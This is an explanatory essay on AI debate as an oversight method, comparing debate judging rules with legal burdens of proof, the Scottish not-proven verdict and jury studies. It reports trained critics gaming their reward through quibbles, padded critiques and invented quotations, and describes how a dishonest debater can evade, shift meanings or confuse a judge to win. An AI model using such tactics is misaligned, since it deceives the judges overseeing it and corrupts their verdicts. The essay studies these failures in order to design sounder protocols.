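The lower bound doesn't settle whether her second idea could work. Li and colleagues also suggest that Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice might allow a better protocol. Neither debater's strategy currently uses this ability to find flaws, because Bob samples at random.

Barnes also objected that the definition of stability excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The original definition did exclude these arguments, because it required errors to shrink from the parts to the conclusion. The corrected version lets errors grow by a factor of ρ, so a short argument of this kind can pass, but checking a long one still takes as much work as a complete search.

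Jacob Pfau, who worked on the safety case sketch, asked whether the proof that a small Bob exists was too weak to matter in practice. He also proposed testing how often stable arguments are available by having debaters argue over whether a textbook's proof of a theorem uses some other theorem. The debaters would see the proof, but the judge couldn't. The honest debater would have to appeal to what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

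Another commenter asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have the same abilities, as two copies of one model would. He thought letting Bob see Alice's thoughts or context should prevent her from hiding anything. He expected that if Alice were a different or stronger model, she would find arguments Bob couldn't defend against. A developer who used an older, trusted model as the estimator would therefore lose the guarantee. This objection applies less to the October protocol, because Bob doesn't need to recognize false claims in it.

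A third objection concerned judges who consistently misjudge some kinds of claim, for example by believing whatever sounds positive. Alice writes the parts and picks which one the judge will see, so she could steer the debate toward claims of that kind. The judge would contradict Bob if he gave honest probabilities, but he might contradict himself if he predicted the judge's errors instead. Irving called this a big issue. A debate can at best reproduce what the judge would conclude after checking everything, and that conclusion may be wrong. He was particularly concerned about using debate to check safety research done by AI, because people like to be optimistic that a new safety method will work.

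### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover-estimator debate. Their questions came from a reading test with passages of several thousand words. The prover and estimator started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and larger AI models stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou trained the estimator after every batch of debates, rewarding accurate probabilities, and the prover every fifth batch, rewarding it for exposing the estimator's errors and reaching correct answers.

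Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probabilities remained erratic. The prover hardly changed from the original model, and its average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters had similar trouble. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the parts had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%, even though it could read the passage.

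Guan and Hou argue that this reveals a mismatch between the incentives at equilibrium and what models learn in training, and they don't think it refutes the theory. A simpler explanation is that the models were too weak to break a question into sensible parts, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Guan and Hou trained the estimator directly on the judges' answers instead of using the protocol's zero-sum rewards, and they kept the debates short. They didn't include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so their results don't show whether the protocol would stop an obfuscated argument from winning.

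## Which judging rules make evasion costly?

An obfuscated argument can win even when every step is clear, because it is too large for Bob to find the false step. Alice can also avoid losing with a short argument through evasion, which means never saying anything specific enough to refute. Bob may know exactly what is wrong with each thing she could mean, but he can't get her to settle on one. More computing power wouldn't help him, so evasion needs a different remedy, which might be a rule that makes Alice commit to one meaning.

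### How debaters avoided the question

In Barnes and colleagues' early debates, people argued in free text. The judges were smart and motivated, could question the debaters, and spent about an hour on a debate, but they still didn't reliably find the right answer. The dishonest debater often ignored questions, and judges lost track of which ones were still open. In a debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked for an explanation, and changed the subject with a new question.

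More careful reading wouldn't have solved this. Barnes told Filan to imagine listening to two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake. A listener who doesn't know the physics can't tell which accusation to pursue.

The same thing happens when only one side speaks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that, in a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, many errors by judges who heard a single human consultant arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

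Barnes and colleagues give examples of evasion but don't count how often it succeeded. They changed the rules as they went along, and Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work.

### The iceberg

An iceberg with a large air bubble in it floats in a tub of water. Alice, who is dishonest, argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over.

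A floating object displaces its own weight in water, and losing the air hardly changes the iceberg's weight. The ice alone therefore takes up about as much room below the waterline as the ice and air did together. But more of the ice is now underwater, because it fills room that the air used to fill. Whether Alice is right about the displacement depends on whether she counts the air as part of "the iceberg".

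| If "the iceberg" means | "Its displacement increases" | "So the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ice | True | Doesn't follow |
| The ice and the air | False | Would follow |

Neither meaning supports the whole argument, but Alice never has to defend both parts at once. She says she meant only the ice if Bob attacks the first part, and the ice and the air if he attacks the second. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

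Bob can try to point out the switch, but Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably when debaters had only 250 characters to explain. They expected the problem to be much worse with less familiar concepts. The judge can't simply rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because the honest debater will inevitably be ambiguous too.

### Making a debater commit

The structured rules that replaced free text required a debater to concede or contest each objection rather than ignore it. A conceded objection became part of the debater's argument, so the judge read the claim together with its weakness. Because the last contested objection decided the debate, Alice could no longer return to the best part of her case and repeat it.

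Narrowing the debate in this way made shifting meanings a bigger problem, since a claim is more ambiguous outside its original context. Barnes considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but a debate could go in far too many directions. The team's solution was cross-examination, which in this protocol means questioning an earlier copy of the opponent.

The system saves a copy of Alice as soon as she makes a statement. Bob can later ask the copy what she meant and quote its answer to the judge. The copy has no information about which part of the argument he wants to attack, so it can't choose the meaning that avoids his objection. If it answers that "the iceberg" means only the ice, Bob attacks the step from displacement to spilled water, and if it answers that the term includes the air, he attacks the claim that the displacement increases.

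Alice could instead be inconsistent, but the rules let Bob repeat his question, say ten times, and choose what to show the judge. If the copy gives each meaning half the time, asking ten times will produce both answers 99.8% of the time. If it answers "only the ice" 90% of the time, asking ten times will produce both about 65% of the time. Otherwise, Bob can plan his attack around the usual answer.

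She might also reply that the question is badly framed. Barnes and colleagues argue that she then shouldn't be able to rely on the claim later, because Bob can quote her refusal. They call their general argument for cross-examination "hand-wavy" and think that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

Cross-examination has stronger support in theory than in practice. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, it expands the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, which is believed to be larger and includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. The practical evidence is a few examples in which cross-examination seemed to help. Researchers can't copy a person, so human debaters had to replay part of the debate when an answer surprised their opponent, and this required good faith. Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the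 game has no equilibrium. Alice's copies would do best by agreeing with each other while remaining unpredictable to Bob, who is a copy of the same model, so training might never converge.

If a randomly chosen debater picks the next subject, a dishonest debater can also stall by returning to the same question every time they are chosen. Barnes and Christiano therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the subject. After each round, both debaters say whether they will do this. If neither will, the debate ends. If both will, one of them is selected at random.

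For example, suppose a win is worth 100 points and each choice costs 2. If Bob needs five choices to reach a real flaw, he pays 10 points and wins 100. If there is no flaw, a dishonest Bob pays 10 points and can win only by fooling the judge at the end. He will still pay if he thinks his chance of fooling the judge is above 10%. A higher price would deter him, but also an honest Bob who has found a flaw many steps away. The case for payments rests on reasoning like this, and Barnes and Christiano give no measurements of how payments affect debates.

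Payments could also help against a debater who saves an attack for the last turn. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a forum post by a former competitive debater, describes AI critics that learned to do this in training. The post recommends a rule from American school debating that bans new arguments in the closing speeches. A commenter pointed out that with payments, Alice could instead buy another round and answer the attack.

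### How courts treat an evasive answer

American courts have a rule similar to the duty to concede or contest. Under the federal rule reprinted in Open Casebook's *Basics of Pleading and Rule 11*, a defendant who must respond to an allegation admits it by not denying it, unless it concerns the amount of damages. DC Courts' *Rule 8. General Rules of Pleading* also requires a denial to fairly respond to the substance of the allegation, and anyone who disputes only part of an allegation to admit the rest. If a patient alleges that her surgeon operated on Monday and was careless, and he disputes only the carelessness, he must admit that he operated on Monday.

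Some lawyers try to avoid admitting or denying an allegation by writing that their client does neither and demands strict proof. A federal court in Illinois rejected this formula in 1998, according to PastPaperHero's summary of *King Vision Pay Per View, Ltd. v. J.C. Dimitri’s Rest., Inc*. The defendants had used it to answer 30 paragraphs of the complaint, and the court treated all 30 as admitted. The State Bar of Michigan reports the same outcome for a defendant who answered "Neither Admit or Deny".

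Parties can also ask each other to admit particular facts before trial. The American Bar Association's *Burden on Responding Party* quotes a 1953 appeals court decision under which a party that receives such a request in effect admits the fact unless it specifically denies it or explains in detail why it can neither admit nor deny it. The other side then doesn't have to prove that fact at trial.

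A debate protocol could count an unanswered objection as conceded. Designers sometimes leave the penalty to the judge instead. The instructions in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) warn debaters that the judge will penalize them for making new arguments without engaging with their opponent's. An automatic concession doesn't depend on the judge noticing the omission, but it would reward a debater for raising so many objections that their opponent misses one. School debaters speak at about 300 words a minute to fit in more arguments. Barnes and colleagues allowed any number of objections but limited their total length to 250 characters.

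Courts can also draw an adverse inference, meaning they assume that evidence a party has withheld or destroyed would have hurt its case. In the English case *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and handed back the empty setting. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

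Modern American courts are more cautious about lost electronic records. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court may presume that the records were unfavorable only if it finds that the party lost them intending to keep them from the other side. A careless party may have lost records that would have helped it. In debate, presuming that missing material is unfavorable makes most sense when the debater must have had it, such as the output of a test it says it ran. For anything else, the judge must first estimate what the debater knows, as in the economic models of silence.

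### The challenger who only says no

Bob can be evasive too. He can say that Alice hasn't proved a step, wait for her to justify it, and then say that she hasn't proved the justification. Each demand takes him a few words but may take her a paragraph to answer. If Alice has to satisfy every doubt, she loses when she runs out of space, and Bob has made no claim that anyone could refute.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) showed that training can produce a critic much like this. They trained one of Google's Gemini models to play both Alice, who solved math problems, and Bob, who criticized her solutions. A weaker model judged each debate eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes for her solution, and Bob's was the remaining share.

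Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions and to raise only flaws that mattered. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Instead, he pointed out steps that Alice had skipped and quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number should be real or complex. The quibbles seldom won him a majority of the eight votes, but he got an eighth of a point for each vote he won. If he conceded and every vote went to Alice, he got nothing. Kenton and colleagues also tried instructing Bob never to suggest that a solution was correct, and he ended up behaving the same way.

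When his critiques had no length limit, Bob made them longer and longer and won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle mistake. With a weaker judge, he invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem.

In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that the honesty of Bob, the critic, doesn't matter much. The user keeps only Alice's first answer after training, so Bob can make the strongest case he can, like a defense attorney. The results partly support them. Alice's accuracy peaked at about 75% and held up as training continued, compared with a peak of 73% when she trained without a critic. They still disliked that Bob wrote in capitals that her solution had a catastrophic flaw. Someone who reads a debate to decide whether to trust an answer would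 also still have reason to worry, since Bob attacks right and wrong answers alike.

Requiring Bob to say which step is wrong and why makes denial harder, because Alice can then answer the objection and the judge can check it. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments could support an objection with, for example, an input that made a program fail. When these critics made mistakes, they mostly endorsed wrong answers rather than inventing flaws. But nobody had trained them to win, so they had not faced the pressure that changed Bob's behavior.

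Reasons also help only if the judge checks them, because an objection can be specific and still be worthless, as Bob's invented quotations show. For one pair of models where the critic made no difference, Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts. The judge had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of them without a critic, depending on the format, but in only 16% to 31% with one. When there was a critic, the judge tended to summarize its objection as testimony.

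A designer could therefore penalize Bob for objections that fail. A commenter on the forum post about debate protocols noted that a critic has no reason to concede unless conceding earns something. Suppose Bob gains 100 points for a successful objection, loses 25 for a failed one, and gets nothing for conceding. He should then object only if he thinks his chance of success is above 20%. But an honest Bob who thinks there is a 15% chance of a serious mistake would say nothing.

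If the rules require Bob to name a faulty step, an honest Bob can't comply when the argument is obfuscated, whatever the penalty. He needs another way to express his doubt, such as the probabilities in prover-estimator debate.

### When an honest debater has no answer

An honest debater sometimes doesn't know the answer to a question. Suppose it can't answer 10% of its opponent's questions, while an evasive debater avoids 60%. If a debater loses the first time it fails to answer, the evasive debater will almost always lose within ten questions, but the honest one will also lose about 65% of the time. Honest debaters trained under this rule would learn to guess when they don't know the answer.

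A defendant who doesn't know enough to form a belief about an allegation can say so, and the DC rule treats this as a denial. Tennessee Courts' *Rule 8.04* goes further and requires proof of some allegations even if nobody denies them, including those against people with a legal disability and certain people whose names and addresses are unknown. These people may be unable to answer.

If a debater answers "I don't know" about a claim, a fair rule would bar the debater from using that claim in its own argument. This has little effect on an honest debater that wasn't relying on the claim, but it weakens Alice's case if her case depends on what "the iceberg" means. The rule follows from what Barnes and colleagues say about refusals, but they didn't test it separately.

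Cross-examination needs a similar allowance. If an honest debater thinks a statement is 50% likely to be true and has to answer yes or no, its copies may contradict each other as often as an evasive debater's. A commenter on Barnes and colleagues' write-up warned that an opponent could exploit this by asking about something so obscure and irrelevant that honest copies would disagree. Letting the copies answer with a probability would help, because they could then all say 50%. The judge should also ignore contradictions that don't affect the argument.

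Judges can't rely on tone to tell evasion from honest uncertainty. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes a language model trained to classify politicians' answers. One politician, asked in 2006 whether he had a specific target for reducing violence, replied, "Enough for the Government to succeed." The model classified this as a clear reply, apparently because it sounded assertive. It also made 16 errors in the other direction, typically mistaking short, blunt replies for hedging. Debaters trained with a judge that had the same weakness would learn to sound definite.

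Any allowance for honest imprecision gives a dishonest debater some room to mislead. In the protocol that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* analyzes, the prover's probability for a disputed step only has to be close to the verifier's estimate. A prover can therefore shift every probability slightly in the same direction without losing a challenge to any of them. The paper's partial remedy is to compare the probabilities over several rounds and look for errors that persist. Honest errors should mostly cancel out if they are as often too high as too low, but checking for this takes the verifier more work.

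## Should a debate end in a winner, a draw or a score?

A debater who dodges every question may leave the judge unable to tell who is right. How much the debater gains depends on which verdicts the judge can give.

Most debate protocols ask the judge which of two answers is better. A judge can choose one without deciding how likely either is to be right, so the question sets no standard of proof. Barnes and Christiano chose this question because they found asking whether a claim is true too ambiguous. For example, "The King of France is bald" is hard to call true or false when France has no king. In their protocol, a debater could propose a different answer to one of the opponent's subquestions, and the debaters then argued over which answer was better.

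In a few protocols, the judge does more than pick a winner. In the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, the judge decided whether Alice's final answer was correct. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the judge ruled on each debater separately, with a confidence between 0.5 and 1, and could find both wrong. It did so in one debate, with a confidence of 0.7 in each ruling.

### Comparing two stories

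Civil courts also compare, according to Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*. In his example, a driver sues over a crash. She says that the defendant was speeding and that the crash injured her neck. He says that he wasn't speeding and that her neck was already bad. Suppose the jurors think each of her points is 60% likely, and that the two are independent:

| | The crash injured her neck | Her neck was already bad |
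|---|---|---|
| He was speeding | 36% | 24% |
| He wasn't speeding | 24% | 16% |

She needs both points, so under a 50% threshold she loses. Cheng would instead have her win if:

P(her story, given the evidence) / P(his story, given the evidence) > 1

Her story is more likely than any of the other three, so she wins. She also wins any case with independent points if she proves each to more than 50%, which removes the paradox that troubled Allen and Stein. The usual 50% rule is a special case of Cheng's. If the defendant's whole story is that hers is false, the two probabilities add up to 1, so the ratio exceeds 1 when hers exceeds 50%.

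But the better of two stories may still be improbable. In 100 cases like this one, 64 defendants would pay money they didn't owe under Cheng's rule, while 36 plaintiffs would wrongly lose under the threshold. Cheng accepts that jurors would reject a plaintiff if both stories were ridiculous. He also says comparing stories is almost certainly the wrong approach if trials are supposed to maximize social welfare.

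The result also depends on how broad a story can be. "I wasn't speeding" is much more likely than "I was driving at 39 miles an hour". Cheng lets a party combine possibilities within one legal element, such as carelessness, but not across elements. A debate has no legal elements to set that limit. Suppose Alice's date for a treaty is 40% likely and no other year is more than 10% likely. Alice wins if Bob has to name a year, but Bob wins if he can answer "some other year". Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits showed the same effect, since the liar won more often when it didn't have to name a digit.

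Schachtman Law's *Reinventing the Burden of Proof*, a post on an American lawyer's blog, objects that a defendant doesn't need a story. In its example, a patient blames a drug for his illness, relying only on an analysis of side effects reported to the regulator. Nobody has studied whether the drug causes this illness, so the manufacturer has no evidence that it doesn't. Its lawyer can only show, by questioning the patient's expert, that the analysis is worthless. The post argues that the manufacturer's story then has a probability of zero, which makes the ratio undefined, even though the patient should clearly lose.

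The arithmetic is mistaken, because a lack of evidence that a drug is safe doesn't make its safety impossible. Cheng also replies that jurors will construct the best story they can for a defendant who doesn't offer one. Still, the post is right that someone can refute an argument without having a better one. Schachtman Law's *The Relative Implausibility of Relative Plausibility* (2025) adds that defendants often can't disprove a claim, and criticizes Allen and Stein for stating without evidence that defendants virtually never rely on a bare denial. Bob is often in a similar position in a debate, since he may be able to show that Alice's proof fails without knowing the right answer.

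A comparison is enough when the user has to choose between two actions, as in the model by Heckett and Conitzer. It can also be useful early in training, when both answers are usually bad, because rewarding the better one is still an improvement. But it is a poor way to decide whether to rely on an answer. If Alice's answer is 30% likely to be right and Bob's is 20% likely, the judge should prefer Alice's, but the user shouldn't act on either.

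### What a draw is worth

In court, the side with the burden of persuasion loses a tie. Cheng's rule has the same effect, because a ratio of exactly 1 isn't enough for the plaintiff to win. Kaplow remarks that legal writers have paid somewhat more attention to who should win at exactly 50% than to why the standard is 50%. But when two debaters in an AI debate each propose an answer, neither is obviously the plaintiff, so a designer may be tempted to split the points.

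Suppose a win is worth 100 points, a draw 50 and a loss nothing. A dishonest debater that argues clearly wins 20% of the time and loses the rest. If it tries to confuse the judge instead, it wins 10%, draws 60% and loses 30%. Confusing the judge halves its wins but doubles its average score, from 20 points to 40. Even if a draw earned only 20 points, confusing the judge would still score higher than arguing clearly.

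The table shows the dishonest debater's average score under this rule and three possible remedies.

| What happens after a draw | Arguing clearly | Confusing the judge to defend a false claim | Confusing the judge to attack a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each debater gets 50 points | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| The debater making the claim loses | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Both debaters lose | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Training ignores the debate | 20 | 25 | 25 |

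Courts solve this by making the claimant lose. This rule gives Alice a reason to defend a false claim clearly, but it gives Bob a much stronger reason to confuse the debate when her claim is true. It makes sense only if the designer thinks that accepting a false claim is worse than rejecting a true one, or that confusion caused by Bob is easier to detect.

If training ignores draws, the average covers only the remaining debates, and the debater wins 10 of every 40. The debater still benefits from creating confusion, because training discourages what it did in debates it lost but doesn't affect what it did in debates it drew. Ignoring draws also discards 60% of these debates, likely the ones about the hardest questions.

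Making both debaters lose is the only rule in the table under which a debater never gains by confusing the judge. However, an opponent that was certain to lose anyway loses nothing by forcing a draw, while the honest debater gives up 100 points. The game also stops being zero-sum, so two copies of the same model might both do better by taking turns to concede, whoever was right. Kenton and colleagues avoided this problem by making the two rewards always add up to 1.

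*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a system that awards points for draws. Its language models question each other's beliefs on subjects where a better argument might overturn any position. If an exchange ends unresolved, the defender gets 0.25 points and the challenger gets nothing. The system uses the exchanges to revise the models' stated beliefs. If a developer used these points to train debaters, defenders would learn to leave challenges unresolved.

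A debate can report a draw to the user without rewarding the debaters for it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* states that prover-estimator debate will return no answer when the prover's argument is too sensitive to small errors.

### Scotland's third verdict

For centuries, Scottish criminal courts could find an accused person guilty, not guilty or not proven. *The effect of verdict system on juror decisions* (Jackson, Curley and colleagues, 2024) explains that not proven had the same legal effect as not guilty. The law didn't define not proven, and judges were discouraged from trying to. The verdict came from a seventeenth-century procedure in which jurors said whether particular facts were proven, and the judge then declared the accused guilty or innocent.

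Jurors were less likely to favor a conviction when they could choose not proven as well as not guilty, even though both acquittals had the same effect. The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* found this in 2018 with 64 mock juries, who each watched an hour-long film of a rape or assault trial. The difference appeared even before jurors had discussed the case. Of the 32 juries that could choose not proven, 26 acquitted, 24 of them by finding the case not proven. The difference in the juries' verdicts wasn't statistically significant, but 64 juries are too few to detect anything except a large effect. The researchers had also deliberately made both trials close.

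Jackson and colleagues combined the results of ten mock trials with 1,778 jurors in total. Offering jurors a third verdict lowered the odds that a juror would convict by about 40%. If half of jurors would convict with two verdicts available, about 38% would convict with three. The share of jurors who convicted fell in nine of the trials and rose in the other, which concerned a death caused by negligence.

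Jurors may have used "not proven" as a compromise, or the word "proven" may have made them look harder for gaps in the prosecution's case. An experiment by Curley and colleagues supports the second explanation, because jurors who could choose only "proven" or "not proven" convicted about as rarely as jurors who had all three Scottish verdicts. The wording of a debate judge's instructions might therefore matter as much as whether they allow a draw. Either way, a designer who adds a draw should expect some judges to choose it when they would otherwise have accepted a claim, much as if the standard of proof had gone up.

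A third verdict could at least give the public information that an ordinary acquittal doesn't. Mock jurors often said that not proven was for cases where the accused was probably guilty but the evidence fell short. According to the Scottish Government's review of earlier research, jurors in one study who chose not proven rated the likelihood of guilt at 58.0 on average, compared with 39.2 for those who chose not guilty. Another study found no significant difference, and about a third of its participants thought the accused could face a second trial after a not proven verdict, although they had been instructed otherwise.

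The Scottish Parliament's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* abolished the not proven verdict, leaving only guilty and not guilty, for trials that began on or after January 1, 2026. In the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* (2025), the justice secretary called not proven widely misunderstood and said it could deny complainers closure and leave a lingering stigma on the accused. The Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025) records that the society still had significant concerns a few days before the change.

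Removing the not proven verdict could have made convictions easier, so the Act also raised the number of votes required from eight to ten. In a letter to the parliament, the Scottish Government (2024) described a jury of 15 with seven votes for guilty, five for not guilty and three for not proven. Under the old rules, this jury acquitted. With only two verdicts and eight votes still required, it would convict if just one of the three not proven jurors chose guilty instead. With ten votes required, all three would have to choose guilty. If fewer than ten jurors favor guilty, the jury must return not guilty, which makes the default verdict explicit.

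### Scoring probabilities

Picking a winner works badly when the honest answer is a probability. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that is 98% likely to be true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge finds out whether the claim is true and picks the debater whose answer was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

Their solution is to score each debater's probability and train the debaters to maximize their average score. A debater's logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what turned out to be true. The scores are negative, and higher is better.

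| | If the claim is true | If the claim is false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest debater (98%) | −0.020 | −3.912 | −0.098 |
| Dishonest debater (99.99%) | −0.0001 | −9.210 | −0.184 |
| Honest debater's lead | −0.020 | 5.298 | 0.086 |

Exaggerating from 98% to 99.99% gains the dishonest debater very little if the claim is true, because 98% was already close to certainty. But it brings a large penalty if the claim is false, because the dishonest debater gave that outcome only a 0.01% chance, 200 times less than the honest debater's 2%.

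In general, if the right probability is p and the other debater says q, the honest debater's average lead is:

p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so no other answer can score better than the honest one on average. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is also proper, but it would give the honest debater a lead of only 0.0004 here, because its penalty for being nearly certain and wrong is much smaller. But a logarithmic score is infinitely bad for a debater who says 100% and is wrong, so a designer may have to cap it.

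The designer must add up the scores across debates rather than turn each one back into a win. The honest debater gains enough from one false claim to offset about 264 true ones. Over 100 independent debates, there is an 87% chance that at least one claim is false, which puts the honest debater ahead. If the designer instead gave each debate to whoever scored higher, the dishonest debater would again win about 98 of the 100.

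The method also relies on the judge finding out whether the claim is true. If the judge accepts every true claim but recognizes fewer than about 19% of the false ones, the dishonest debater's average score is higher. Even honest debaters may be bad at estimating probabilities. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* found that language models are too confident of winning, most clearly when a model debates a copy of itself and its chance must be exactly 50%. A proper scoring rule would penalize this overconfidence in training, and so would prover-estimator debate, which rewards Alice for finding errors in Bob's probabilities.

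The judge can also produce the score. Kenton and colleagues, for example, rewarded Alice with her share of eight votes to smooth the reward. An argument that raises her share from two votes to three increases her reward, so training can build on it even though she would still lose a majority vote. The drawback is that partial confusion is also rewarded, as Bob's quibbles were. A false answer that splits the votes evenly earns Alice 0.5, the same as a draw worth half a win.

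### Damages in proportion to probability

Some legal scholars have proposed a similar rule for civil cases, under which a defendant who is 60% likely to be liable would pay 60% of the damages. Some American courts already do something like this when a doctor's negligence has reduced a patient's chance of survival.

Cheng discusses a well-known puzzle that shows how the rules differ. A bus forces a driver off a dark road, and all she can say is that it was blue. One company runs 80% of the blue buses in town. Under a 50% threshold, the company pays for all of her losses, and under a proportional rule, it pays for 80% of them. Under Cheng's rule, it pays nothing. He thinks courts start with the two sides at even odds and ask only which story makes the evidence more likely, and the company is about as likely to run 80% of the blue buses whether or not the bus was its own. He acknowledges that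 this ignores base rates. By the same reasoning, the organizers of Cohen's rodeo would lose their case against a spectator even if 999 of the 1,000 spectators hadn't paid.

The proportional rule works well in the rodeo case because each spectator would pay 50.1% of the price of admission, and the organizers would collect the equivalent of the 501 admissions they were owed. It also gives every bus company a reason to drive carefully. Under a threshold rule, the largest company would pay for every accident of this kind and its competitors for none.

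But proportional damages are less accurate in individual cases. Suppose the driver lost $100,000. Under a threshold rule, the company pays the full amount even though its bus wasn't responsible 20% of the time, so the average error is $20,000. If the company pays $80,000 instead, it pays $20,000 too little when its bus was responsible and $80,000 too much when it wasn't, so the average error is $32,000. The largest possible error falls from $100,000 to $80,000, so the proportional rule is better only if large errors are disproportionately harmful.

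A proportional rule would also reward weak claims. A claim that the judge considers 20% likely earns nothing under a 50% threshold but a fifth of the full reward under a proportional rule. A debater with no stronger claim would therefore gain by making it.

Proportional scoring works even worse if the debaters state the probabilities themselves. Suppose a debater's reward is the probability it gave to what turned out to be the case, rather than the logarithm of that probability. In Barnes and Christiano's example, the honest debater would average 0.961 and the dishonest one 0.980, so a debater could raise its reward by exaggerating. A plaintiff can't exploit proportional damages this way, because the court decides how likely her claim is.

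## Do human and AI judges apply the standard they are given?

A judging rule works only if the judge follows it. A judge told to "accept the claim only if you are 90% sure" may misinterpret the instruction, or may understand it and decide on other grounds.

### What the legal phrases mean to judges and jurors

Jury instructions don't usually give percentages, so researchers have asked people to supply them. For *Burdens of Proof* (1982), McCauliff sent a questionnaire to every federal judge in the United States, and about 170 gave a figure for each of the three main standards. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a later survey of 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts. It also gives the results of Simon and Mahan's *Quantifying burdens of proof* (1971), which covered about 400 judges, 69 jurors from one Illinois county and 88 students. The table shows the average answers.

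| | Preponderance | Clear and convincing | Beyond reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal judges, 1981 | 55% | 75% | 90% |
| Mostly state judges, 2007–2012 | 54% | 73% | 90% |
| Simon and Mahan's judges | 61% | – | 89% |
| Simon and Mahan's jurors | 73% | – | 79% |
| Simon and Mahan's students | 73% | – | 89% |

The judges' average figure for the criminal standard has hardly changed in four decades, and it is close to the 91% that follows from Blackstone's ratio. But individual judges disagree. Of the 171 who gave McCauliff a figure for reasonable doubt, 21 said 100%, which would lead a court to acquit everyone if it took the figure literally. One explained that proof "must be 100% beyond a reasonable doubt", which treats having no reasonable doubt as having no doubt at all.

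The jurors' civil and criminal standards differed by only six percentage points. The sample was small, but Berg's *Quantification of standards of proof thresholds in criminal and civil litigation* also found that participants set the civil standard far too high, at 80%. In the 1,000-claim example, a judge who required 73% when the designer meant 50% would accept only the claims rated 0.9.

These surveys once helped overturn a verdict. In a 2004 case in Washington, D.C., the only evidence against a boy accused of robbery was the victim's identification, and she put her certainty at seven or eight out of ten. The appeals court reversed the finding of guilt two to one, partly because it read Simon and Mahan's survey as showing that hardly any judge would convict at 80%. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold".

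People also may not act on the percentages they give. Simon and Mahan describe an earlier experiment in which people listened to a recorded trial. Half gave a verdict, and the other half gave the probability that the defendant had committed the act. Comparing the two groups can reveal the standard people actually use. If 30% of the first group convict, and 30% of the second group put the probability above 75%, the working standard is about 75%, even if people say they use a different one. A debate designer could measure a judge's working standard in the same way.

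### Mock jurors under different standards

Kagehiro and Stanton ran mock trials with students in 1985 to see whether the stated standard changes verdicts. Legal definitions of the standards had no effect. When the instructions instead required 51%, 71% or 91% certainty, the side with the burden won less often as the number rose. Kagehiro's *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* (1990), a review of this research, reports that combining the number with the legal definition also worked.

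The wording of a standard sometimes affects people's decisions. In a 1976 experiment by Kerr and colleagues with 645 students, those told that almost any doubt counts as reasonable were the least likely to convict. In *Determinations of mental retardation*, 139 students decided whether a defendant had an intellectual disability, and both the choice of standard and the use of a number affected their decisions.

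Stating the standard as a number can fail too. McKinlay (2017), in *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions*, gave 67 law students a mock civil case in which the evidence made liability 70%, 51% or 50.01% likely. Telling them that "more probable than not" meant 51% didn't solve the problem of wrong verdicts. Lariviere (2015), in *Mock jurors made mistakes assigning liability*, likewise concluded that mock jurors disregarded the civil standard even when the standard and the evidence were both precise. Participants may have understood the number but been unwilling to hold someone liable on statistics alone, as in Cohen's rodeo example.

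McKinlay's case also shows why a designer should write the exact rule. Evidence that makes a claim 50.01% likely meets a standard of "more than 50%" but fails one of "51%".

### Can AI judges follow a written standard?

No published experiment appears to have given an AI judge the same cases under different legal standards of proof. Researchers have tested AI jurors under a single standard. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided sexual assault cases and had a higher threshold for guilt than human jurors.

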